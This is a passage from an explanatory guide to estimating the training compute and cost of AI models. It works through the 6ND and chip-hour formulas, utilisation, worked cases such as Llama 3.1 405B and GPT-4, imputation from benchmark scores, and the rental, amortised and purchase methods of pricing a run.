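The European Commission (2025) misstates this rule in its guidelines to the AI Act. It says that attention is negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the text length, but it should compare the model's width with that figure instead. By the Commission's version, attention would be negligible for a model with a million parameters even with texts of 131,072 tokens.

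#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generating each token takes a forward pass, which uses 2N FLOP, and training on it takes another 6N. The total is 8N per token if every generated token is used in training. If the model generates ten answers of equal length for every one used in training, each training token requires 20N for generation and 6N for training, or 26N in total. Applying 6ND to the training tokens would then count less than a quarter of the compute. Some methods also run other models to grade the answers, which adds more forward passes.

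This omission was minor when the EU was drafting the AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. But Beam's main reinforcement learning run took more than twice as many GPU-hours as its pretraining. The published figure of 1.71 × 10²¹ FLOP for Limite covers pretraining, fine-tuning and learning from another model's solutions, but not reinforcement learning. If a developer reports its pretraining tokens but not how many tokens the model generated during reinforcement learning, the hardware-based method is the only practical way to estimate compute for that stage.

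#### Frozen parameters and image models

The factor of six can also be too high, because some fine-tuning methods freeze most of the parameters and adjust only the rest. These methods don't calculate how the error depends on the frozen parameters, which saves two of the six operations for each one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, therefore counts four operations per frozen parameter. If nearly all parameters are frozen, 6ND is about 50% too high.

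Many image models apply the same parameters to different parts of a picture, so their compute depends on the size of the picture as well as the number of parameters. For these models, Epoch AI counts the connections in the network, which gives the right number of multiplications even when connections share a parameter. Counting connections requires detailed knowledge of the model's design, so calculating compute from the chips used is often easier.

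### The hardware-based formula

The hardware-based method uses this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, not the number of parameters. L is how long the chips ran, in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilisation. If the number of chips changed during the run, the total compute is the sum of the formula's results for each period.

The Commission uses the formula on an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. With the hours converted to seconds, a peak speed of about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the result is:

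200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

Three of the inputs are usually published. Technical reports and model cards (the short data sheets that accompany released models) often give the type of chip and either the GPU-hours or the number of chips and days. The chip's manufacturer publishes its peak speed. Utilisation is the least certain input, because developers often don't report it. If the image generator's true utilisation was 30%, its training compute was only 6.5 × 10²² FLOP.

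This method works for any kind of training, including reinforcement learning and systems that search through many possible moves, as long as the utilisation figure is right for each stage. But it can't separate the compute used by techniques that ran on the same chips at the same time, and it misses computation on anyone else's hardware. If a developer generated training data by paying for access to another company's model, those operations don't appear in the developer's GPU-hours.

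#### Number formats

Chips can store numbers with different levels of precision. A 16-bit number takes up half as much memory as a 32-bit number, and an 8-bit number takes up a quarter as much. Chips calculate faster with the shorter formats. The H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s applies to a common 16-bit format (BF16). NVIDIA gives a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for an 8-bit format (FP8).

The number format doesn't change the FLOP count, because the Commission and Epoch AI both count an 8-bit multiplication as one operation, the same as a 16-bit one. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can therefore train the same model with the same FLOP in fewer GPU-hours. The saving is less than half, because such runs usually keep some calculations in 16-bit, and memory and communication don't speed up as much.

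Peak speed and utilisation have to refer to the same number format. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful FLOP/s, it is running at about 40% of its 16-bit peak, or 20% of its 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by 40% would give twice the correct result.

When a developer doesn't state the number format, Epoch AI's *AI training compute database* assumes the most likely one, which is typically 32-bit for models from before 2019. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained on a single chip, Epoch AI estimates that missing information about the format and the chip's settings could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

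Data sheets often also list a higher speed, marked with an asterisk and usually double the ordinary one. A chip can reach it only if a fixed share of the model's parameters are zero and the chip skips them (sparsity). Epoch AI considers this speed relevant only for running finished models, so a training estimate should use the lower number.

#### Utilisation

Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% as the usual range for chip utilization when training language models. Epoch AI's examples include 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Assuming 40% for both would overestimate GPT-3's compute by a factor of 1.6 and underestimate LaMDA's by a factor of 1.4.

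"Utilisation" has several meanings, so even a developer's published figure can lead to errors. Monitoring software often reports "GPU utilisation" as the share of time in which a chip was doing anything. That can be close to 100% for a run that reaches 40% of peak speed, and using it in the formula would make the compute estimate about two and a half times too high.

#### Recomputation

Recomputation creates a smaller discrepancy. The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, which take a lot of memory to store for a large model. To save memory, the software can discard most of them and recalculate them when needed. If it recalculates all of them, the chips do a second forward pass and perform 8N operations per token instead of the 6N that would be enough with more memory.

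These extra operations add nothing to what the model learns, and the Commission allows developers to leave them out of the count. The most common measure, model FLOP utilisation, also excludes them. Some developers instead report utilisation based on all the operations the chips performed. With full recomputation, a run with 40% model FLOP utilisation would reach 53% by that measure, and using 53% in the formula would give a result a third higher than 6ND.

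### Llama 3.1 405B calculated both ways

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and published almost all the inputs for both methods, which makes it a good test case. The model is dense, meaning that it uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. *Llama 3.1*, a page of technical notes on the model, gives the amount of training data as 15.6 trillion tokens. The architecture-based formula gives:

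6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The match between this figure and the estimate from the model's size shows that the inputs are consistent, but it isn't independent evidence if Meta calculated its budget with the same formula.

Erben and colleagues also cite a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, which includes attention. They say about 95% of the training used texts of around 8,000 tokens and 5% used texts of 131,000 tokens. Attention adds 4% to the compute for the shorter texts and 67% for the longer ones, or about 7% overall, which gives 4.07 × 10²⁵. Even this may be slightly high, because Meta increased the text length in six stages, so many of the roughly 800 billion tokens in the long-text phase came in texts shorter than the maximum, and because it prevented the model from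 comparing tokens across unrelated documents in the same sequence.

Detailed counts can also differ from each other. NVIDIA gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for training the model on one sequence of 8,192 tokens. At that rate, 15.6 trillion tokens would take 4.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP without any long texts. NVIDIA's count may include comparisons between each token and later tokens, which a language model ignores. That would explain most of the difference.

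The GPU-hours come from Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's documentation. It lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta trained in a 16-bit format, so at peak speed the chips could have performed:

30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Dividing the compute by this maximum gives an implied utilisation of 34.5% with the simple formula and 37% with the detailed count. Meta reported 38 to 43%, depending on the number of chips and the length of the texts.

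Lost time could explain the small remaining gap. Meta measured utilisation while training was running, but the GPU-hours presumably include interruptions. During one 54-day period, the run stopped 466 times, about once every three hours. Meta says that more than 90% of the elapsed time was spent on useful training. Multiplying its 41% utilisation for most of the run by 90% gives 37%, the same utilisation that the detailed count implies.

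That match may be partly luck, because "more than 90%" could also mean 97%. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%. The GPU-hours may also include post-training, since the documentation describes them only as the total time for training each model. Recomputation isn't a likely cause, because Meta avoided it for texts of 8,000 tokens.

Working forwards from Meta's utilisation of 41% gives a similar result. The GPU-hours come to 4.50 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 19% more than the 6ND estimate and 11% more than the detailed count.

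#### Wrong inputs in a news report

Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 39.3 million GPU-hours and 16.55 trillion tokens to train. Both numbers come from Meta, but the GPU-hours are the total for this model and two smaller ones, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The token count is a projection Meta made from small experiments when deciding how large the model should be, rather than the number used in training.

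With these inputs, 6ND gives 4.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the implied utilisation is 29%, well below what Meta reported. This gap should prompt a reader to check the GPU-hours. The wrong token count would be much harder to notice, because it raises the 6ND estimate by only 6% and happens to bring it close to the detailed count.

Notebookcheck also mentioned the 54 days without explaining that they covered only part of the run. A reader who multiplied 54 days by 16,384 chips would get 21.2 million GPU-hours, 31% too few. With that many chips, 30.84 million GPU-hours would take 78 days.

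### How closely the two methods agree

The two methods differ by less than 20% for Llama, which is closer than usual. Epoch AI applied both to a few models in 2022 and found differences of up to a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues cite this work as showing that the methods agree within a factor of two, even when some inputs are guesses. They also compare the methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database and report that the results differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

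Both comparisons use Epoch AI's data and include only models whose developers published enough to apply both methods. Compute may be harder to estimate for models from more secretive developers. Accuracy to within a factor of two is not enough for some purposes. Under the EU's rules, for example, a developer's own estimate is expected to be accurate to within 30%.

The two methods are not fully independent when the developer supplies the utilisation. To calculate model FLOP utilisation, a developer normally multiplies the number of tokens processed per second by the operations per token, then divides the result by the peak speed of the chips. The operations per token come from 6N or a similar formula. Multiplying that utilisation by the peak speed reverses the calculation. Comparing the two methods can still reveal a wrong number of tokens or GPU-hours, but it can't show whether 6N was the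 right number of operations per token.

It is therefore often better to start by calculating utilisation than by assuming a value for it. Dividing 6ND by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed gives the implied utilisation, which should be between 20 and 60%. DeepSeek-V3's published GPU-hours can be tested in the same way.

An implied utilisation above 100% is impossible, so at least one input must be wrong. A value between 60 and 100% suggests that the GPU-hours cover only part of the training, that the estimate uses total instead of active parameters, or that the run used 8-bit numbers but the calculation used the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers.

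A very low value may mean that the GPU-hours include other models, failed runs or reinforcement learning, or that D includes repeated text only once. But it can also be correct, as with the 14% for Beam's pretraining.

Even with good disclosure, a large gap between the two estimates can remain unexplained, as with the smallest Llama 3.1 model. Meta's documentation lists 1.46 million GPU-hours for this 8-billion-parameter model. If the model processed 15 trillion tokens, the number *UberWeb* gives for a Llama model of that size, 6ND yields 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of only 14%. At 40% utilisation, the GPU-hours would correspond to 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times as much.

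Attention explains some of this, because it is a larger share of the work in a narrow model. If 5% of the training used the longest texts, as it did for the 405-billion-parameter model, the implied utilisation rises to about 17%. The rest could come from inefficient training or from extra runs that Meta included in the GPU-hours. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which, so an estimate for this model needs a wide range.

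Erben and colleagues recommend combining the two results with a harmonic mean, an average that is closer to the lower value. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Averaging is reasonable here because the two results were already close. If they differ by a factor of three, one of them probably uses a wrong input, and it is better to find that input than to average the results.

### Common errors

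| Error | Effect on the compute estimate |
|---|---|
| Using total instead of active parameters | 31 times too high for Trinity Large |
| Counting repeated text only once | 42% too low for Beam |
| Leaving out attention | 7% too low for Llama 3.1 405B, but 40% too low if all its texts had 131,072 tokens |
| Leaving out text generation in reinforcement learning | 25% too low if training uses every answer, 77% too low if it uses one in ten |
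| Using the 8-bit peak speed with a utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak | 2 times too high |
| Using a utilisation figure that includes full recomputation | 33% too high |
| Using the GPU-hours of a whole model family | 27% too high for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Counting a combined multiplication and addition as one operation | 2 times too low |

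## Estimating compute when the developer discloses little

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish the size of their leading models or the chip time used to train them, so outsiders have to fill in the missing inputs to either formula from leaks, spending, electricity use or test scores. Epoch AI did this for a mid-2025 list of 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision. It gave no number for eight other models, only a judgement that they were above the 10²⁵ threshold.

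### Ranking the evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Partial disclosure by the developer, such as a rough cost | A range for one model | Often vague about which stages it covers |
| Leak or press report of cluster size and duration | An estimate for one run | Hard to verify, and the utilisation is still a guess |
| Data-centre power and satellite images | An upper limit on the chips at a site | Doesn't show what the chips were doing |
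| A company's total compute spending | An upper limit on all its training runs together | Experiments and serving customers take most of it |
| Benchmark scores | A rough estimate when nothing else is available | Depends on how efficiently the developer trained the model |

The order is only approximate, since a detailed leak can be better than a vague official statement. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains how Epoch AI assigns confidence labels based on such evidence. If a technical paper gives 30,000 H100 chips for 45 days, the estimate is "confident", even if the paper doesn't give the utilisation. Utilisation of 30 to 50% would put the compute between 3.5 and 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well within the factor of 3 that the label allows. An estimate based on a detailed leak, an engineer's remark on a podcast or the size of a data centre is usually labelled "likely", which means within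 a factor of 10. An estimate based on other models with similar abilities is "speculative", or within a factor of 31. All three are 90% intervals, so the true figure should fall outside the range for about one estimate in ten.

Compute estimates based on partial disclosures can still span a wide range. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used that figure to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The upper bound is about nine times the lower because "a few tens of millions" is imprecise and the price of a chip-hour and the chips' utilisation are unknown.

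### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without giving its size, training data or hardware. Leaks put the cluster at about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the training time as 90 to 100 days. Over 95 days, with a peak speed of about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, the most the cluster could have done is:

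25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to a utilisation of 34%. At 50%, the same cluster would have done 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time.

All of these inputs are uncertain, so the next table gives each one an illustrative range around the reported value. The middle column is the geometric mean of the low and high values.

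| Input | Low | Middle | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 | 24,500 | 30,000 | 1.5 |
| Days | 80 | 98 | 120 | 1.5 |
| Utilisation | 25% | 35% | 50% | 2 |
| Compute (FLOP) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 |

The inputs are multiplied together, so their ranges multiply too: 1.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 4.5. But the extremes require all three inputs to be at the same end of their ranges, which is unlikely if the errors are independent. In that case it is better to combine the ranges on a logarithmic scale, by squaring the logarithm of each ratio, adding the squares and taking the square root:

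√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 0.90

Since e^0.90 is about 2.5, the top of the combined range is 2.5 times the bottom. If each input range is a 90% interval, the 90% interval for GPT-4's compute is about 1.4 to 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Utilisation adds more to the width of this interval than the other two inputs do, so a more accurate chip count would narrow it only a little.

This interval is too narrow if the leak was wrong. The chip and duration figures could both be off in the same direction, or the reported run could have been only part of the training. That is a reason for the much wider "speculative" label in Epoch AI's documentation, although Epoch's list of large models calls the same estimate "low-precision", a step above speculative. Taken literally, the speculative label's factor of 31 would allow anything from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

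The labels are also coarse because each one covers a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size together, and reflects whichever is least certain. A model with a good compute estimate can have a low-confidence label because its parameter count is a guess.

### Electricity and spending

Power capacity limits how many chips a company can run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses. That comes to about 1,380 watts per chip, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 73,000 H100s. For Grok 4's data centre, Epoch AI used higher multipliers of 2.03 and 1.2, which would reduce this to about 59,000. When a company hasn't disclosed its power capacity, satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment can help analysts estimate it.

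According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its power capacity over time. Its capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That is only about 1,090 watts per H100-equivalent, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

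Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cross-checks this against media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and finds broadly similar capacity. The check is easy to repeat. If OpenAI's capacity grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during the year, it averaged about 900,000, which gives a total of 7.9 billion chip-hours. Dividing $16 billion by that total gives about $2 per chip-hour, a normal rental price for an H100.

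Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing capacity fairly well, but they have much more difficulty estimating how much of it went into one model. Lee calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. A single run of that length at the site could therefore use at most roughly 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but the largest run there could have been a tenth of that size.

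A developer's total compute spending is also a weak guide to the size of a single training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet concludes that the final training run for OpenAI's flagship model became smaller.

### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

Benchmarks are standard tests of a model's abilities. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on them, so analysts can estimate a model's training compute from its scores. Epoch AI calls this imputation and used it for models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

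To estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, relating score to the logarithm of compute for models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute at which each curve matches the model's score and takes the median across all available benchmarks. This gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

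High scores are less informative about compute because the curve flattens near the top. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 50% on some benchmark, and one trained with ten times as much scores 88%. If the curve is a standard logistic function, going from 50% to 52% takes about 10% more compute, while going from 94% to 96% takes about 63% more. Differences in how developers word the questions could easily shift a score by two points, so scores on a test that the best models have nearly solved are weak evidence of their compute.

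To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute, fitted the curves to the others and imputed the missing values.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Imputed divided by known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
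| Smallest Llama 3, whole family left out | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Middle Llama 3, whole family left out | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Largest Llama 3, whole family left out | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that needs no information from the developer. But there are only seven results, and the two for the largest Llama model, one fitted with the smaller models in its family and one without, differ by a factor of 1.8. Errors for closed models could also be larger, because the test includes only models whose developers published enough to calculate compute directly.

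#### Where imputation fails

Imputation assumes that the developer got about as much performance per FLOP as the developers of the comparison models did. The largest error in the table is for DeepSeek-V2. It is an efficient mixture-of-experts model, so its scores match those of models trained with several times as much compute.

The same bias affects newer models. Because algorithms improve about threefold each year (2 to 6 times, according to Epoch AI), curves fitted to last year's models would overestimate the compute of a typical new model by about the same factor. Epoch AI tried to limit this bias by fitting only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it did not impute a value for Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out too late.

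Distillation causes a similar error. A small model trained on a larger model's answers can score well after little training of its own, because it benefits from the compute that went into the larger one. Few developers rule this out, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training had not involved a larger or more expensive model.

Compute is even harder to estimate for reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step and use extra compute each time they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques can let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, so an imputed figure could be about ten times too high. Epoch AI did not impute one for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since nearly all leading models now use such training, imputation is mainly useful for models from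 2024 and early 2025.

Image and video models have no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI compared video models with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and judged that OpenAI's Sora used more than 10²⁵ because users preferred its videos and OpenAI had more chips. This method gives a guess about whether a model exceeds a threshold, but no figure for its compute.

Imputed figures also can't serve as evidence of how performance depends on compute, because that relationship is already built into them. Epoch AI advises researchers to filter them out of such analyses.

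### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two reasonable methods can give very different estimates for the same model. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates a cluster of about 63,000 H100s running for 122 days, which gives 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's list of large models gives only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter as much. The low end of the cluster ranges, 40,000 chips for 90 days, gives 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation, which is still above the listed figure.

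The cluster estimate could be too high, because it relies on satellite images of one site and a guess at when training began and ended. But the imputed figure would also be low if GPT-4.5 performed poorly for its size. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. The cluster estimate is probably the better guide, because its inputs are at least about the training run itself.

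Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier whole-numbered GPT models had each used around 100 times as much compute as the previous one, and GPT-5 would have needed more than 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern.

Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New reasoning techniques then made it worthwhile to expand post-training, and tripling such a small budget adds little to the total cost. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could match it for about a ninth of the total cost.

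These techniques explain how GPT-5 could have been better with less compute. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because that would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning on a larger model needs more experiments and more high-quality tasks, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. A smaller model is also cheaper to run. OpenAI's prices are consistent with GPT-5 being smaller. It charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 at release and $1.25 for GPT-5. Prices also depend on profit margins and chips, but a sixtyfold difference is hard to explain unless GPT-5 is much smaller.

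No one outside OpenAI has published a cluster size or training time for GPT-5 that would settle whether its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. The conclusion that it did is more reliable than any specific estimate for either model, because it depends only on which model used more. It is less secure if GPT-4.5's true compute was close to the imputed figure, since GPT-5 would then have had to use even less. When experiments are included, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

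### Models released in 2026

Epoch AI predicted in the same article that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The available figure, nearly 10²⁷ operations for GPT-6 Astra, supports this and is roughly four times the cluster estimate for GPT-4.5. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites the figure from the *New York Times* and gives no range or confidence label.

A statement about the hardware helps to check whether the 10²⁷ FLOP figure is plausible. PC Gamer reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train the model. If they were recent Blackwell chips, with a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and ran at 40% utilisation, 10²⁷ FLOP would take 116 days. On H100s it would take more than 290 days. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for faster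 chips and better algorithms. The figure is therefore plausible with Blackwell chips and doubtful with H100s. If the run lasted only two months, the total would be about half as large, even with Blackwell chips.

In December 2026 Anthropic gave an official upper limit for most of the Claude models it released that year, disclosing that they used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that many used considerably less. backslashN (2026) notes in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic later confirmed that this includes post-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* attributes the statement to Anthropic's chief science officer.

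The word "most" in the disclosure allows for exceptions, so the disclosure gives no upper limit for Anthropic's best model. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, could still have used more. Few other figures are available for 2026, and in May Epoch AI acknowledged that it had limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025.

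### How past estimates have held up

Later disclosures have rarely been precise enough to confirm or correct an outside estimate. In one of the better cases, Epoch AI had imputed the compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by early January 2025, and later that month Amodei wrote that the model had cost "a few $10M's" to train. At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, Epoch's listed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $50 million. That fits Amodei's description, but so would a cost half as large or nearly twice as large.

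Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 is only an indirect check on the estimates for its 2025 models. Epoch AI had estimated that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, with a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, and labelled the estimate speculative. If most of the newer and better Claude models took less than 10²⁶, the central figure looks high, though the lower half of the range is still plausible.

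The disclosure also bears on Epoch AI's extrapolation that there would be around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Other developers could still release enough models to reach that number, but Anthropic has contributed fewer than its position at the frontier would suggest.

Some apparent confirmations are circular. Inflection said its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. It had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2, and Epoch AI assumes the newer model used at least as much. Dividing by 40% gives at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, close to the estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵. But Inflection didn't train GPT-4, so unless it had inside information, its 40% figure also depended on an outside estimate.

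### What a speculative estimate can support

A factor of 31 in either direction makes the top of the range almost a thousand times the bottom. For Claude Opus 4, the label alone would allow 4.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even the low end is far above the roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP used for GPT-3, but the range is too wide to show whether Opus 4 took more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. If a model has its own stated range, as Opus 4 does, that range is more useful than the label.

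Comparing two speculative estimates is even less reliable. If their errors are independent, the estimates must differ by a factor of about 130 before the 90% interval for their ratio excludes equal compute. Shared assumptions can make the comparison more reliable, because an error common to both estimates, such as in the assumed utilisation, cancels out in the ratio.

Speculative estimates are more useful in large groups, where individual errors tend to average out. When Epoch AI added 11 imputed values to a comparison of Chinese and other models, the main results barely changed. Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every model in the same way, such as failing to account for better algorithms.

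#### How the error bars get lost

News coverage can leave out how uncertain an estimate is, as happened with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI put the training at 246 million H100-hours and the cost at $490 million, and warned of significant uncertainty because both figures were based on vague public statements from xAI, the model's developer. Ukrainska Pravda's headline, *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*, states the cost as a fact. The article says the number is an approximate estimate, but not how uncertain it is.

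The calculation can also make the cost estimate look more certain than it is. Epoch AI calculated the cost from rental prices and again from the purchase price of the chips plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. Both calculations use its estimate of how much chip time the run took, so their agreement doesn't show that this estimate is right. Varying the rental price from $1.90 to $2.20 per hour changes the cost only from about $470 million to $540 million, but if the chip time estimate is off by a factor of two, the cost will be too.

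There is reason to doubt one of the inputs. At peak 16-bit throughput, 246 million H100-hours would yield 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 implies a utilisation of 57%, above the 30 to 50% that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs. At 40% utilisation, the same chip time would yield 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Charts and spreadsheets also lose information about how reliable an estimate is. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* marks speculative models with question marks in some plots, but the marks are lost when someone copies a number into an article. One version of Our World in Data's chart shows only whether the developer reported the compute or Epoch AI estimated it, so a careful calculation from published parameter and token counts has the same colour as a guess from benchmark scores.

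If a compute figure is unexplained, a reader can look up the model in Epoch AI's database, which gives a confidence label and usually the method. It is best to quote the figure and its range in the same sentence. For example, "GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP" overstates the precision of an estimate that is more accurately described as "about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on leaked hardware details and probably correct to within a factor of a few."

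## Turning compute into money

Analysts convert GPU-hours into dollars using one of three prices: what the chips would cost to rent, how much of their value the run used up, or what the whole cluster cost to buy. For the same run, the highest estimate can be more than twenty times the lowest.

### One run priced three ways

The earlier hypothetical run of one million GPU-hours now uses a thousand Nvidia H200 chips for a thousand hours, or about six weeks. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory.

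The rental method multiplies GPU-hours by an hourly price, which normally covers the server, network, building and electricity. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives $2.35 per hour for an H100 on a one-year contract in March 2026, based on a survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. If we assume the same price for the H200, the run costs $2.35 million.

The purchase method adds up what the cluster cost to buy. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts a server with eight H200 chips at about $450,000, or about $56,000 per chip. Networking equipment adds about 23%, bringing the total to roughly $69,000 per chip, or $69 million for the 1,000-chip cluster.

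The third method charges the run only for the value that the chips lost while it lasted. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, assume that a chip loses value because newer chips do more computation per dollar. They set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip keeps 10^−0.14, or about 72%, of its value after one year. Their formula is:

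amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start of the run × (GPU-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

A year has 8,760 hours, so the middle term converts GPU-hours into years of chip use. The last two terms give a loss rate of about 32% a year. This is higher than 28% because it applies to the full starting value, while the actual loss shrinks as the value falls. With new chips, the invented run costs $69,000 × 114 × 0.32, or about $2.5 million. Electricity adds about $0.1 million at typical US industrial prices.

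| Method | Cost of the invented run | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rental | $2.35 million | What would a developer without chips pay to repeat the run? |
| Amortised cost plus energy, new chips | $2.6 million | How much did the run cost the owner of the chips? |
| Amortised cost plus energy, chips bought a year earlier | $1.9 million | The same |
| Purchase of the cluster | $69 million | How much money does a developer need before it can start? |

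The purchase price is a poor measure of the run's cost, because the owner still has about 96% of the cluster's value when the run ends. But it is relevant to who can afford to train such a model. The rental price can matter to an owner too, because if customers would have paid $2.35 million for the chip time, using it for training means giving up that income.

### The Cottier study

Cottier and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Stanford, applied these methods to models released up to the end of 2023 that were among the ten most compute-intensive at the time of their release. The first version of the paper covered 45 models and the revised version 41. In both, the amortised cost of the final training run, including energy, grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016. The revised version gives a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost is harder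 to estimate, raises the growth factor to about 3 a year.

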